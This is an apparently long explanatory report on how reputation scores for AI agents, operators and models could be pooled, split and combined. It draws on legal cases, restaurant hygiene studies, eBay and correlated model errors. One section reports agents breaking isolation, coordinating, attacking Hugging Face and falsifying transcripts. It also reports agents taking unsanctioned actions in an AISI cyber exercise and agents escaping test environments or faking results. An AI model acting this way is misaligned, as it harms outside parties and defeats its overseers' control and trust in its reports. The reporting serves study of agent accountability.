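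Averages and event penalties therefore suit different kinds of misconduct. Someone has to establish what happened before imposing a large penalty, and investigating thousands of small bookkeeping errors would cost more than the errors themselves. An average needs no such investigation and is good for detecting a small decline spread over many tasks.

### Splitting the operator

Pooling at the operator's level assumes that the score-keeper knows which instances share an operator. The bookkeeping company could split into 100 companies with 20 instances each, all using the same staff and instructions. These would be shell operators, legally separate but run as one business.

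Splitting a company into shells weakens deterrence even if nobody cheats on the scores. Suppose the company's good name is worth $200,000 in future profit. The prospect of losing all of it would deter a $5,000 theft. If the company splits into 100 shells, each has about $2,000 of future profit to lose, so the same theft is profitable. Fines deter a poorly funded shell no better than they deter an A-corp with few assets.

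New York taxi owners used this method to limit what they paid accident victims. In *Teller v Clear Service Co* (Street, 1958), a trial judge described the Ackerman family's 300 cabs, which were divided among 150 companies with the same officers and serviced in the family's own garages. One cab had hit a woman and fractured her pelvis. The company's representative offered her $3,500, explaining that the company had only a $5,000 bond for such claims and two cabs worth $2,300 each. Each cab also had a city licence worth about $17,000, but an injured person could not claim it.

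Such arrangements had become common. Street reported that the number of companies owning fleet cabs had risen from 380 in 1937 to 2,120, while the number of cabs had fallen from 8,424 to 6,816, so the average company went from 22 cabs to about three. Street accepted that some owners may have been seeking lower taxes, but concluded that most wanted to avoid paying substantial damages.

In *Walkovsky v Carlton* (Fuld, 1966), New York's highest court considered whether a victim could hold a company's owner personally liable. William Carlton was a shareholder in ten companies, each with two cabs and, according to the complaint, only the $10,000 of insurance that the law required. A man run down by one of the cabs sued both Carlton and the companies, arguing that splitting the fleet was a fraud on the public.

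The court voted five to two to reject the claim against Carlton as the man had presented it. Fuld, writing for the majority, distinguished two grounds for holding others liable for a company's debts. If the ten companies were parts of one business, the whole business could be liable for the accident. But Carlton himself would be liable only if he was running the business in his personal capacity, for instance by moving his own money in and out of the companies as he pleased. Carrying little insurance and dividing the fleet among companies were not enough to make him liable. Fuld reasoned that thousands of drivers legally owned one cab through a company with the same minimum insurance, and if that was too little to protect the public, the legislature should raise it.

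Judge Keating disagreed. He thought Carlton had deliberately left the companies with too little money to pay for accidents that were bound to happen. He argued that the law required minimum insurance so that victims would receive something, not to protect owners who could afford more. He would have made shareholders who took part in such a business personally liable.

The injured man then amended his complaint to say that Carlton and the others had run the fleet in their individual capacities, and an appeals court accepted the new complaint, according to the ruling published by Leagle, a legal reporting service. In *Walkovsky v. Carlton* (1968), the New York Court of Appeals agreed that it was sufficient, but the man still had to prove his claim at trial.

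Fuld's distinction is useful for scoring agents because a marketplace can combine the records of companies that operate as one business without making their owner personally liable. It could look for the evidence that mattered in the taxi cases, such as shared management, staff and money, as well as shared agent instructions and payment accounts. It can also act on weaker evidence than a court would need to take someone's savings, although wrongly merging two records would still harm an innocent operator.

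The parallel is limited because people hailing a cab in the street rarely knew which company owned it, so an owner who split a fleet lost little or no goodwill. An agent operator that splits loses the benefit of its long record, and each new company has to win customers without one. An operator with a good name may therefore profit more from splitting off only part of its business. The bookkeeping company could keep routine invoices under its established name and move large payments, where a theft or a costly mistake is more likely, to a shell company that it could abandon.

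## What happened when restaurants, sellers and internet users shared a reputation?

Restaurant chains offer a real-world test of whether owners are more tempted to exploit a shared name when they control only one outlet than when they control all of them. In many chains, headquarters runs some outlets, while franchisees own others under the same name and look after their own profits. Customers usually can't tell which kind they are eating in.

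Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene*, compared chain and independent restaurants in Los Angeles County. Their data cover every hygiene inspection from July 1995 to December 1998, a total of 127,111 visits to 24,304 restaurants, 2,632 of them in chains. Inspectors scored each restaurant out of 100, deducting, for example, 5 points for food at the wrong temperature and 3 for evidence of cockroaches. Until 1998 hardly any customers saw the results. Inspectors could not impose fines and closed restaurants only in extreme cases, so the fear of losing customers was one of the few outside pressures to keep a kitchen clean.

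In November 1997, a local television channel broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurants. Two months later, inspectors began giving each restaurant a window card showing an A for a score in the 90s, a B for the 80s or a C for the 70s. Diners could now see each outlet's own hygiene grade as well as the chain's name.

### Company outlets and franchisees

The table shows the average score of company-owned outlets minus that of franchised outlets. A negative figure means the franchisees scored higher.

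| Chain | Franchised outlets | Gap before the cards | Gap after the cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chains | 977 | 1.10 | −0.17 |
| El Pollo Loco | 24 | 4.91 | 0.98 |
| Burger King | 61 | 4.89 | −0.10 |
| KFC | 49 | 3.37 | −1.21 |
| Jack in the Box | 39 | 1.53 | 1.61 |
| Taco Bell | 42 | −0.05 | −0.33 |
| McDonald's | 147 | −0.69 | −1.19 |

Before the grade cards, franchised outlets had slightly dirtier kitchens on average than company-owned ones, and the difference disappeared once each outlet was held accountable for its own grade, as the free-rider effect predicts. But the average gap was only about one point, and it varied widely between chains. At Burger King, the gap equaled roughly one food-temperature violation per inspection, while at McDonald's, franchisees' kitchens were slightly cleaner than the company's.

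Closer supervision may account for some of this variation. Headquarters can inspect its franchisees, and Jin and Leslie found that chains with a larger share of their American outlets in Los Angeles County had better hygiene there. Other things being equal, a chain with all its American outlets in the county would have scored about 5 points higher than one with almost none there. Jin and Leslie attribute this difference to easier monitoring when a chain's outlets are close together.

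The averages could also reflect differences in neighbourhood or cuisine, so Jin and Leslie compared restaurants in the same city and adjusted for such characteristics. Chain restaurants scored 3.7 points higher than similar independents, and franchised outlets scored 0.6 points lower than company-owned ones. When Jin and Leslie followed the same restaurants over time, franchised outlets gained 1.1 points more from the cards than company-owned outlets did.

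The evidence of free-riding has some weak points. The county did not record which restaurants were franchised, so Jin and Leslie inferred it from whether the owner's name was a person's or a company's. A restaurant whose franchisee had set up a company would be counted as company-owned, which would tend to hide a real gap between the two groups. In one version of the analysis, which adjusted for both the city and each restaurant's later scores, the franchise effect was close to zero.

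Outlets that changed hands give mixed evidence too. Before the cards were introduced, 34 franchised outlets became company-owned, and their average score rose from 79.6 to 80.9, as the theory predicts. But 20 company-owned outlets became franchised, and their average rose more, from 78.9 to 83.2. Either kind of owner may make improvements when taking over an outlet.

### What the grade in the window added

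The cards raised scores by more than the gap between franchised and company-owned outlets would suggest. Company-owned outlets improved by almost 10 points, from 82.9 to 92.7. A single owner controlled all of a chain's company outlets and so could not free-ride on anyone else's effort, yet the chain's name had still left plenty of room for improvement.

One likely reason is that diners rarely see the kitchen, and someone who falls ill may not know which meal was responsible. A customer of the bookkeeping company is in a similar position if an agent files an expense under the wrong heading and nobody notices. Neither an operator's record nor an instance's can deter faults that are never recorded.

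Los Angeles introduced public measurement and a separate grade for each outlet at the same time. Publishing an average for each chain, based on the same inspections, might have achieved much of the same improvement, but the county never tried it. The study therefore shows that adding inspection grades for each outlet to a shared name works well, but not how much of the benefit came from the inspections and how much from the separate grades. An agent marketplace could test this by having experts check a random sample of finished jobs and publishing the results by operator in one part of the market and by smaller units in another.

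Part of the improvement may also reflect more lenient scoring. Once a score of 89 meant losing the A, some inspectors may have become reluctant to deduct the point that took a restaurant below 90. However, Jin and Leslie's earlier work linked the cards to a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness, so the kitchens probably did get cleaner.

The results are also harder to interpret because scores cannot go above 100. As restaurants improved, they bunched near the top, and the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of their spread, fell from 14.7 to 7.7. The chains' lead over independents also shrank by about half, from roughly 6.6 points to 3.6. Jin and Leslie interpret this as the cards replacing the incentive that the chains' names had provided, but bunching could produce much the same result. Bunching explains Burger King's results less well, because halving the gap there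 would have left franchisees about 2.5 points behind, and they caught up completely.

Jin and Leslie estimate that reputation had already improved hygiene at chains about 70% as much as the cards did at independents. The simple averages suggest closer to half, since independents improved by about 13 points. By either estimate, sharing a name improved hygiene substantially, but less than showing customers the inspection results did.

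### Which part of an agent service is like a restaurant?

An outlet's grade is useful because restaurants differ in lasting ways. Before the cards, two inspections of the same restaurant differed by 8.8 points on average, while inspections of two randomly chosen restaurants differed by 13.5. Last season's score was therefore only a modest guide to tonight's meal. A difference of 8.8 points is almost a whole letter grade, so a card based only on the latest inspection could easily change from A to B without any lasting change in the kitchen.

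The bookkeeping company's 2,000 equally reliable instances have no such differences. The 50 accounting firms that license its name are much more like restaurants, because each works in its own way and will still be there next year. The Los Angeles results therefore support grading each firm separately. They are weak evidence about records that an operator can easily abandon, because a restaurant owner can't close after a bad inspection and reopen elsewhere within seconds.

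Some independent restaurants had kept clean kitchens without a chain's name or a grade card. Jin and Leslie suspected that customers in some areas were better informed, because they returned often or talked to neighbours who did. They ranked areas by average hygiene, and the ranking was stable in the two years before the cards were introduced but changed sharply afterwards. This fits their theory, since the cards would matter most where customers had known least.

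More direct measures of repeat custom gave less convincing evidence. Restaurants in areas with many hotel workers, where tourists should make up more of the trade, had slightly better hygiene, the opposite of what Jin and Leslie expected. If repeat custom does matter, reputation would give short-lived agent instances a weaker incentive than it gives almost any restaurant, because few customers will meet the same instance twice.

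### Small groups and large ones

Laboratory markets avoid many of the complications of real restaurants because experimenters decide what buyers can know. In *Group reputations*, Huck and Lünser (2010) set up markets in which sellers were tempted to exploit buyers' trust. Depending on the market, sellers could build no reputation, an individual reputation, or only a reputation shared with a group of sellers.

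Despite the free-rider effect, small groups resisted the temptation and built good reputations. In larger groups, Huck and Lünser report, trust broke down.

Group size could matter because members share the loss when one of them cheats. Suppose a seller gains $20 by cheating a buyer, and the group then loses $100 of future profit, split equally among its members. The seller's share of that loss is about $33 in a group of three, which exceeds the gain, but only $10 in a group of ten. In this example, cheating becomes profitable when the group has more than five members, but that threshold would change if cheating were more profitable or buyers reacted more strongly. The experiment therefore supports a warning about large groups, but it doesn't provide a maximum size that an agent marketplace could copy.

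For this purpose, the bookkeeping company's 2,000 instances count as one member because one operator controls them all, while the 50 accounting firms count as 50.

*Sustaining Group Reputation* describes another experiment, which tested two ways a group might keep its members honest. Players repeatedly met new partners in a trust game, in which one player gains only if the other honours their trust. They knew which group a partner came from but not the partner's own history. The experimenters varied whether players received information about group members' past transactions and whether members could punish others in their own group.

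Sharing information made a group's history harder to escape. Good conduct early on improved the group's later prospects and bad conduct worsened them, much as newcomers in Tirole's model suffer for an old scandal.

Punishment inside the group could solve a different problem, because it can reach the individual who caused the damage even when outsiders see only the group. For example, the threat of losing the bookkeeping company's licence can deter an accounting firm even if customers never learn the firm's name.

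Both experiments studied people, who may refuse to cheat out of fairness or loyalty to their group even when they would gain from cheating. An agent instructed to maximise profit may show no such restraint, so the success of small human groups might not carry over to groups of agents with separate goals, although it is more relevant to the people who run accounting firms.

### When one bad seller drives buyers away from the rest

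Sellers can hurt one another's business even when each has a separate record. *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) studied eBay, where buyers can see each seller's feedback. It found that a buyer who had a bad purchase from one seller was less likely to return to eBay at all, so honest sellers lost business because of unrelated sellers.

Suppose one in 20 botched jobs drives a customer away from an agent marketplace, and each lost customer would have brought the other operators $400 in profit. Each botched job then costs the other operators $20 on average. The careless operator's score doesn't include this cost, so even an accurate score gives the operator too little reason to be careful. The marketplace could also charge the operator $20 for each botched job, if it can tell which jobs were botched.

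On eBay, ordinary feedback was a poor guide to a seller's quality because many dissatisfied buyers left no review. Nosko and Tadelis therefore divided a seller's positive reviews by all its sales, including those without a review. If two sellers each make 100 sales and receive no complaints, but one gets 80 positive reviews and the other 50, both have a perfect rating by the usual method. They score 80% and 50% on Nosko and Tadelis's measure.

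They also tested the measure in an experiment. eBay gave better sellers more prominence in the search results of randomly chosen buyers, and those buyers were more likely to come back. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of satisfied and dissatisfied customers, who may differ in other ways. But the measure relies on silence being a bad sign. If a customer's software posts a positive review after every job, or never posts any, then whether a review appears depends on how someone configured the software, not on the customer's experience.

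### Sharing an internet address with strangers

Franchisees choose to join a chain and sellers choose to join eBay, but people who share an internet address usually haven't chosen one another and may not know they are sharing one. The older addressing system, IPv4, has only about 4.3 billion addresses, so many internet providers send the traffic of hundreds or thousands of customers through one address. Websites that keep records by address treat these customers as a single visitor.

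Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites, reported in 2025 that users who share an internet address can be slowed down because of what others using it do. This can happen even when nobody misbehaves. If 1,000 people share an address and each sends a website one request every five minutes, the website receives 200 requests a minute from that address. A limit of 100 a minute would be generous for one person but would block half of this group's ordinary requests.

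Actual misconduct makes the problem worse. Suppose one user in 1,000 is abusive, abusive users are spread randomly across addresses, and a website detects every case of abuse and blocks the address it came from. The share of innocent users blocked then depends heavily on how many people share each address.

| Users per address | Innocent users blocked |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 10 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 9.4% |
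| 1,000 | 63% |

The proportion of abusive users is the same in every row, but people whose provider has few addresses for its customers are more likely to be blocked for something they didn't do. If abusive users cluster behind the same addresses, the website will block fewer innocent people, but those who share an address with the abusers will fare even worse.

Blocking innocent subscribers also does little to deter abuse, because they can't identify or stop the culprit. The provider can usually work out which subscriber was responsible, so a complaint to the provider is more likely to reach someone who can act. The company that licenses the name to the accounting firms is in a similar position, but unlike the provider, it chose the firms and can expel them.

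Agent operators can end up in such pools too. Several may rent servers from the same cloud company and send their agents' requests through the same IP addresses. If a spammer's agents get one of those addresses blocked, the bookkeeping company's agents can also lose access to a customer's bank. The bank would have recorded the misconduct against an address that both operators use but neither controls.

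### Blocking one address out of quintillions

The newer system, IPv6, creates the opposite problem because it has enough addresses to give one user many. A home connection commonly comes with a block of 2⁶⁴ addresses, about 18 quintillion, and many phones and laptops change addresses regularly to protect their users' privacy. If a website blocks one address, an abusive user can send the next request from another in the same block.

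Blocking a single IPv6 address therefore harms few innocent people but is very easy to evade. This is like suspending one of the bookkeeping company's instances, which the company can replace in seconds. A website can instead treat the whole block of addresses as one visitor. The user then can't evade a ban by switching addresses within the block, but the ban may also cut off other people in the same household or office.

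Even then, the website has to guess how many addresses one customer controls. Some providers give each customer one block of 2⁶⁴ addresses, while others give each customer 65,536 such blocks. If the website bans one block at a time, a customer with 65,536 blocks can return from each of the other 65,535. If it bans all 65,536 at once, it may cut off 65,536 customers of a provider that gives each customer one block.

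The website could start by banning the smaller block and widen the ban only if abuse continues from neighbouring blocks. This would spare many innocent users, but a patient attacker could do a lot of damage before the ban was wide enough to stop them, and could also deliberately provoke a wider ban to cut off the neighbours. The website would have to guess much less if the provider disclosed how many blocks each customer has. An agent marketplace needs the equivalent information about operators, because the behaviour of two instances does not reliably show whether they belong to one company or to two companies that use the same model.

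## What does a record attached to the model show, and what does it miss?

Two companies that use the same model share its faults. Every copy of a model runs on the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the network responds. If those weights lead one copy to mistake a credit note for a second invoice, they will probably lead other copies to do the same. One customer's bad experience is therefore evidence about every agent that uses the model, including those run by other companies. But thousands of copies repeating one mistake don't provide thousands of separate pieces of evidence, so a model's record can be much less informative than its length suggests.

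### How often copies fail together

Researchers measure shared mistakes by asking one model the same question many times, or by asking several models once each. They then calculate the correlation between the errors. It is 0 if one failure makes another no more or less likely, and 1 if the answers to each question are either all right or all wrong.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven models to judge ten times whether each answer agreed with a reference answer. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, had three models attempt each maths problem 32 times. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compared nine models from seven families on tests of reasoning about short texts. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative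 LLMs* (2026) used five models for a more practical task, sorting software packages. The last column of the table shows how many independent answers would carry the same information.

| Study | Answers per question | Error correlation | Worth in independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Martinez | 10 from one model | 0.50–0.93 | 1.1–1.8 |
| Yu and colleagues | 32 from one model | 0.45–0.59 | 1.7–2.1 |
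| Kohli | 1 each from 9 models | 0.33–0.39 | 2.2–2.5 |
| *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* | 1 each from 5 models | 0.52 | 1.6 |

Suppose a model gets 10% of invoices wrong, with an error correlation of 0.6 between copies that read the same invoice. If one copy gets an invoice wrong, the chance that a second copy will also get it wrong is 10% + 0.6 × 90%, or 64%.

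Different instructions reduce the correlation slightly. When Yu and colleagues gave each attempt a differently structured prompt, the correlation fell in 55 of 60 combinations of model and test, and the average drop across all 60 was 16%. Two operators who give the same model different instructions will therefore see somewhat different mistakes, but most of the shared weakness remains.

Switching to another developer's model doesn't remove it either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guesses. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *How Many Humans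 Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models were equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes.

Failures can also go unrecorded when the model grading the work makes the same mistakes as the model that did it. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct. A marketplace that has a model grade its agents' work should choose one from a different developer than the agents' models and have people check a sample.

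All these studies used short questions with known answers. Zhang and Martinez tested small models, as did Yu and colleagues. Agents that use tools and keep notes over a long job may diverge more. But Kim and colleagues' finding about accuracy gives no reason to expect better models to make more varied mistakes.

### Why 2,000 instances may count as ten

The figures in the last column of the table come from a standard formula in survey statistics. If *n* outcomes are independent, the variance of their average is the variance of a single outcome divided by *n*. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of *r*, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, because each outcome tends to move with the other *n* − 1. The record is then only as precise as a record of

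*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent outcomes. Take one outcome from each of the bookkeeping company's 2,000 instances, with a correlation of 0.1:

2,000 / (1 + 1,999 × 0.1) = 2,000 / 200.9 ≈ 10.

With a failure rate of 10%, the typical error in the estimated rate is 9.5 percentage points, compared with 0.7 points for 2,000 independent outcomes. More instances would barely help, because the equivalent number of independent outcomes can never exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between outcomes. Here that limit is 10.

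The value of 0.1 is only an illustration. It is lower than the correlations in the table because the company's instances normally work on different invoices, so they fail together only when their invoices have something in common, such as a new tax rule or one supplier's confusing layout. If the correlation were 0.01, the 2,000 outcomes would be worth about 95 independent ones, and at 0.001, about 667.

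A marketplace could estimate the correlation from how much the weekly number of failures varies. If the company completes 2,000 tasks a week and failures are independent, the number of failures will typically differ from 200 by about 13. If it typically differs by about 190, the correlation is 0.1.

Varied evidence is more informative than a lot of similar evidence. Suppose the 2,000 outcomes come from 20 operators doing different kinds of work, with 100 outcomes each. If outcomes have a correlation of 0.1 within each operator's work and zero between operators, each group is equivalent to about 9 independent outcomes and the whole record to about 183. This is a strong argument for keeping a record for the model, because that record can draw on many operators, while even a very busy operator may see only a narrow range of conditions.

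However, an average over varied work can hide failures concentrated in one group of cases. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) distinguishes models that fail together in general from models that fail together on one vulnerable group of cases. Suppose 2% of invoices are in a foreign currency and every copy of a model gets them wrong. These errors add only two percentage points to the model's failure rate, but the model would be useless to a customer who deals entirely in foreign currencies.

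### 700 of 1,200 agents

Copies of a model in different circumstances can also behave very differently. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' transcripts and messages in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for the safety group Redwood Research.

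OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The rate of participation on the research model's record would depend on which agents are counted. The 700 are at most a few per cent of all the agents launched, but 58% of those that used the message board. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% joined. This last figure suggests that copies in the same situation mostly made the same choice, so much of the difference between agents came from what they had encountered. For example, many of those that looked for a way to cheat had been given a task that was impossible to complete as instructed.

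For prediction, the model's record should show how copies behave in a given situation, and an instance's own record helps show which situation it has been in. A score-keeper who knew only that an agent ran on this model could not tell whether it had joined the board or had never found it.

The 700 decisions were not independent either, because agents recruited and directed one another. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine received work that traced to a single coordinating agent. Agents also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, so a record that relies on an agent's own logs may be wrong.

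The details may be unreliable because Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

### 122 test runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a smaller incident later the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people or organisations. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

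| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing runs is fairer than comparing actions, because a single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally prone to such behaviour and all the runs were independent, Mythos 5 would look at least this much worse by chance only about 2% of the time. But the runs were not fully independent, since later agents found and used accounts and material that an earlier one had left behind. The 2% figure therefore overstates the evidence that Mythos 5 was riskier in this exercise.

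Even for Mythos 5, 34 of the 43 runs involved no unsanctioned action. AISI accepts part of the responsibility. It gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' safety filters for cyberattacks, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

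A model's record should therefore note the conditions under which a failure occurred. Customers can't buy either model in the configuration AISI tested, so a bookkeeper choosing between them shouldn't read 21% and 3% as the risk of an agent attacking someone while checking invoices. The incident still matters to that choice because it shows what Mythos 5 can do when it is stuck and has few restrictions.

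### Whom a model's bad record moves

A bad record reduces the developer's sales. The developer can fix a fault for everyone at once by retraining the model, whereas hundreds of operators would each have to discover the fault and work around it.

A record attached to the model combines the results of careful and careless operators. Suppose 100 operators use a model equally often. Ninety check its work carefully and have a failure rate of 10%, while ten don't and have a failure rate of 30%. The model's overall failure rate is 12%. A customer who sees only that figure will slightly underrate the careful operators and greatly overrate the careless ones.

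In Nocke and Strausz's terms, the developer is the global player and each operator is a local one, so operators can free-ride on the model's reputation. The developer could cut off careless operators, as the bookkeeping company could expel a careless accounting firm, but it would lose paying customers, and it may never see the operators' finished work.

A careful operator can do little to improve a model's record. It could switch models, but it would have to test the new one and adapt its instructions, and the new one would probably share some of the old one's faults. The operator could also hide the model's name, which would protect its own sales but deprive customers of useful information.

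### Who is to blame?

When a payment goes wrong, the operator and the developer can each blame the other, and whichever one the record leaves out has a reason to do so. If failures go only on the model's record, the bookkeeping company can cut back on checking and blame the AI. If they go only on the operator's record, the developer can dismiss a real fault in the model as poor instructions.

Comparing operators can often show whether the model or an operator caused a rise in failures. If failures rise at 50 unrelated operators on the day a developer updates its model, the update is the likely cause. If they rise at only one, that operator has probably changed something. This method can miss a fault in the model that careful operators' checks catch, because failures will then be visible only at careless operators, who will appear to have caused them.

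*The wrapper problem*, a forum post about agent reputation, proposes giving each tool and model inside an agent its own record, so that praise and blame can go to whoever built it. A new agent made from proven parts would then start with some reputation. The post acknowledges that dividing the credit is hard. One reply suggests rerunning the same tasks with the same model and tools while varying how the agent uses them.

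Suppose such tests give these failure rates for the bookkeeping company:

| | With a final check | Without a final check |
|---|---|---|
| Better model | 6% | 7% |
| Worse model | 10% | 18% |

The company uses the worse model and has dropped the check, so its failure rate is 12 points above the best in the table. How much of that increase is due to the model depends on the order in which the two changes are made. If we start from the better model with a check and change the model first, that adds 4 points, and dropping the check then adds 8. In the opposite order, dropping the check adds 1 point and changing the model adds 11. *The wrapper problem* mentions a standard solution from game theory, the Shapley value, which averages each change's effect over all possible orders. It assigns 7.5 points to the model and 4.5 to the missing check.

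The calculation soon requires a lot of testing, because an agent with seven replaceable parts has 128 possible combinations, even with only two versions of each part. It also measures how much each part contributed to the failures, not who should have prevented them. If the company knew the model was weak and could have added a final check for a few cents, customers could reasonably hold it responsible for all 12 points.

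Finding the cause of a serious incident may require access that only the developer can give. Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack and did not investigate how its behaviour had developed in training. METR now wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, The Decoder reports. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. OpenAI both developed and operated the model in the Hugging Face case, so it had no other company to blame, but customers still needed to know whether the model or the test was at fault.

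### Proving which model is running

A model's record is useful only if the agent runs on that model. An operator might advertise a well-regarded model and use a cheaper one, or a hosting company might do the same to the operator. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls this model substitution and explains why it is hard to detect. Customers see only the answers, not the model itself or the computers that run it. A dishonest provider can recognise test questions and send them to the advertised model, or mix answers from both models to make the difference harder to spot.

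Substitution harms the advertised model's record as well as the customer. Suppose the bookkeeping company sends 10% of its tasks to a cheap model that fails 30% of the time, while the advertised model fails 10% of the time. The company's overall failure rate is 12%, and the extra failures go on the advertised model's record even though the substitute caused them. An operator could also blame a well-known model for a mistake that a cheap substitute made.

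*API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test for this kind of partial substitution. Honest providers also change how a model answers, for example by adding default instructions or adjusting its randomness. These changes usually affect all the answers a little, whereas substitution adds a few answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to give. The test measures how improbable each answer would be for that model, corrects for any shift across the whole batch, and raises an alarm if more answers still look out of place than honest settings would produce. In trials on real services and on deliberately mixed answers, it kept false alarms under control and detected low rates of substitution with relatively few questions.

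Even with a perfect test, an auditor can detect substitution only after receiving a substituted answer. If a provider replaces 5% of answers at random, the auditor needs to ask 59 questions for a 95% chance of receiving at least one substituted answer. The questions should also resemble ordinary work, so that the provider can't pick them out.

Bookkeeping agents are harder to audit than a service that returns a model's answers directly. The customer may see only a corrected spreadsheet, after the operator's software has processed the model's answer. *The wrapper problem* suggests signed logs of each call to a tool, or secure hardware that certifies which program ran, though both cost money. If the developer signed a receipt for each call to its model, an operator couldn't blame a model it had never called. But the receipt wouldn't prove that the operator had used the model's answer.

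A model's name is also an unreliable guide to whether it differs from another model. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A marketplace that treated them as separate sources of evidence would count nearly the same mistakes twice.

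### Should a new version keep the old record?

Developers update their models often, and a new version may be better at some tasks and worse at others. A marketplace could start a new record for every version, carry over part of the old one, or keep the same record until a major change.

Suppose the old version succeeded on 900 of 1,000 tasks. The table applies Jøsang and Ismail's formula on the day of the update and after 50 tasks with the new version. In the middle row, the old record counts as 100 tasks, with 90 successes. In the last row, the marketplace has classified the update as minor and keeps the whole record.

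| Rule | Score on release | After 50 tasks, if 10% still fail | After 50 tasks, if 30% now fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reset | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Partial carry-over | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Reset only after major changes | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Fully resetting a model's record after each update exposes a bad update fastest, but it also leaves a slightly improved version of a trusted model with no record. Developers could release a trivial update to escape a bad record, or might put off fixing a fault to keep a good one.

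Keeping the whole record until a major change avoids penalizing developers for small repairs, but somebody has to decide what counts as major. A developer would like to call an update major only when its record is bad, since that would reset the record. Small changes can also add up. Ten minor updates that each raise the failure rate by one percentage point would take it from 10% to 20% without triggering a reset. Real improvements are also slow to show in a long record, as in the bookkeeping company's pooled record.

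Partial carry-over is a reasonable compromise, and past updates can help the marketplace choose how much to carry over. Suppose a model's failure rate typically changes by about three points from one version to the next. However long the old record is, it can't predict the new rate more closely than that. A sample of 100 independent tasks would leave about the same uncertainty, so the old record should count as about 100 tasks. Carrying over a fixed share would be a mistake, because even 10% of a million-task record would far outweigh the new version's early results.

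If the marketplace publishes serious incidents separately from the score, it can keep a dated entry for each one under the version involved, along with any independent evidence that the developer has fixed the problem. The operator's record should continue when the model is updated, because the operator is still responsible for testing the new version before using it.

The marketplace can also test both versions itself instead of relying on the developer's description of the change. Shared mistakes help here, because they make a difference between the versions easier to detect when both do the same tasks. Suppose the old version fails on 40 of 400 invoices and the new one on 60. If the versions were equally good and worked on different invoices, the new one would do at least this much worse by chance in about one in 60 tests. Now suppose they worked on the same 400 invoices and both failed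 on 36 of them. The new version then failed on 24 that the old one got right, and the old one failed on four that the new one got right. If the versions were equally good, a result at least this lopsided against the new one would arise by chance in about one in 11,000 tests.

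## How can records at several levels be combined?

A marketplace can let a new instance start with part of its operator's record, just as a new version of a model can start with part of the old version's. The instance's score then combines the whole group's record with the instance's own. This combined score predicts better than either record alone, but an operator can still escape a bad score by replacing the instance. Deterrence requires further rules that apply to the operator, and each of them places some burden on honest operators.

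### Starting from the group's average

Let *m* be the average success rate of the group, and let that average count as much as *k* tasks. After *s* successes in *n* tasks of its own, an instance's score is

(*k* × *m* + *s*) / (*k* + *n*).

Jøsang and Ismail's trust score is the special case in which *m* is 0.5 and *k* is 2.

Suppose the bookkeeping company's instances are no longer equally reliable, because each keeps notes on its own customers and some of the notes are misleading. If *m* is 0.90 and *k* is 20, a new instance starts at 0.90. One that succeeds in only 10 of its first 20 tasks falls to (18 + 10) / 40 = 0.70. That is halfway between its own success rate of 50% and the group's 90%, because its 20 tasks now carry the same weight as the group's average.

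The right value of *k* depends on how much the instances really differ. If their true success rates have a standard deviation of σ, then

*k* = *m*(1 − *m*) / σ² − 1.

| Standard deviation between instances | *k* | Score after 10 successes in 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unlimited | 0.90 |
| 3 points | 99 | 0.83 |
| 6.5 points | 20 | 0.70 |
| 10 points | 8 | 0.61 |
| 15 points | 3 | 0.55 |

In the top row the instances are identical, so an instance's own record reveals only its luck and the score ignores it.

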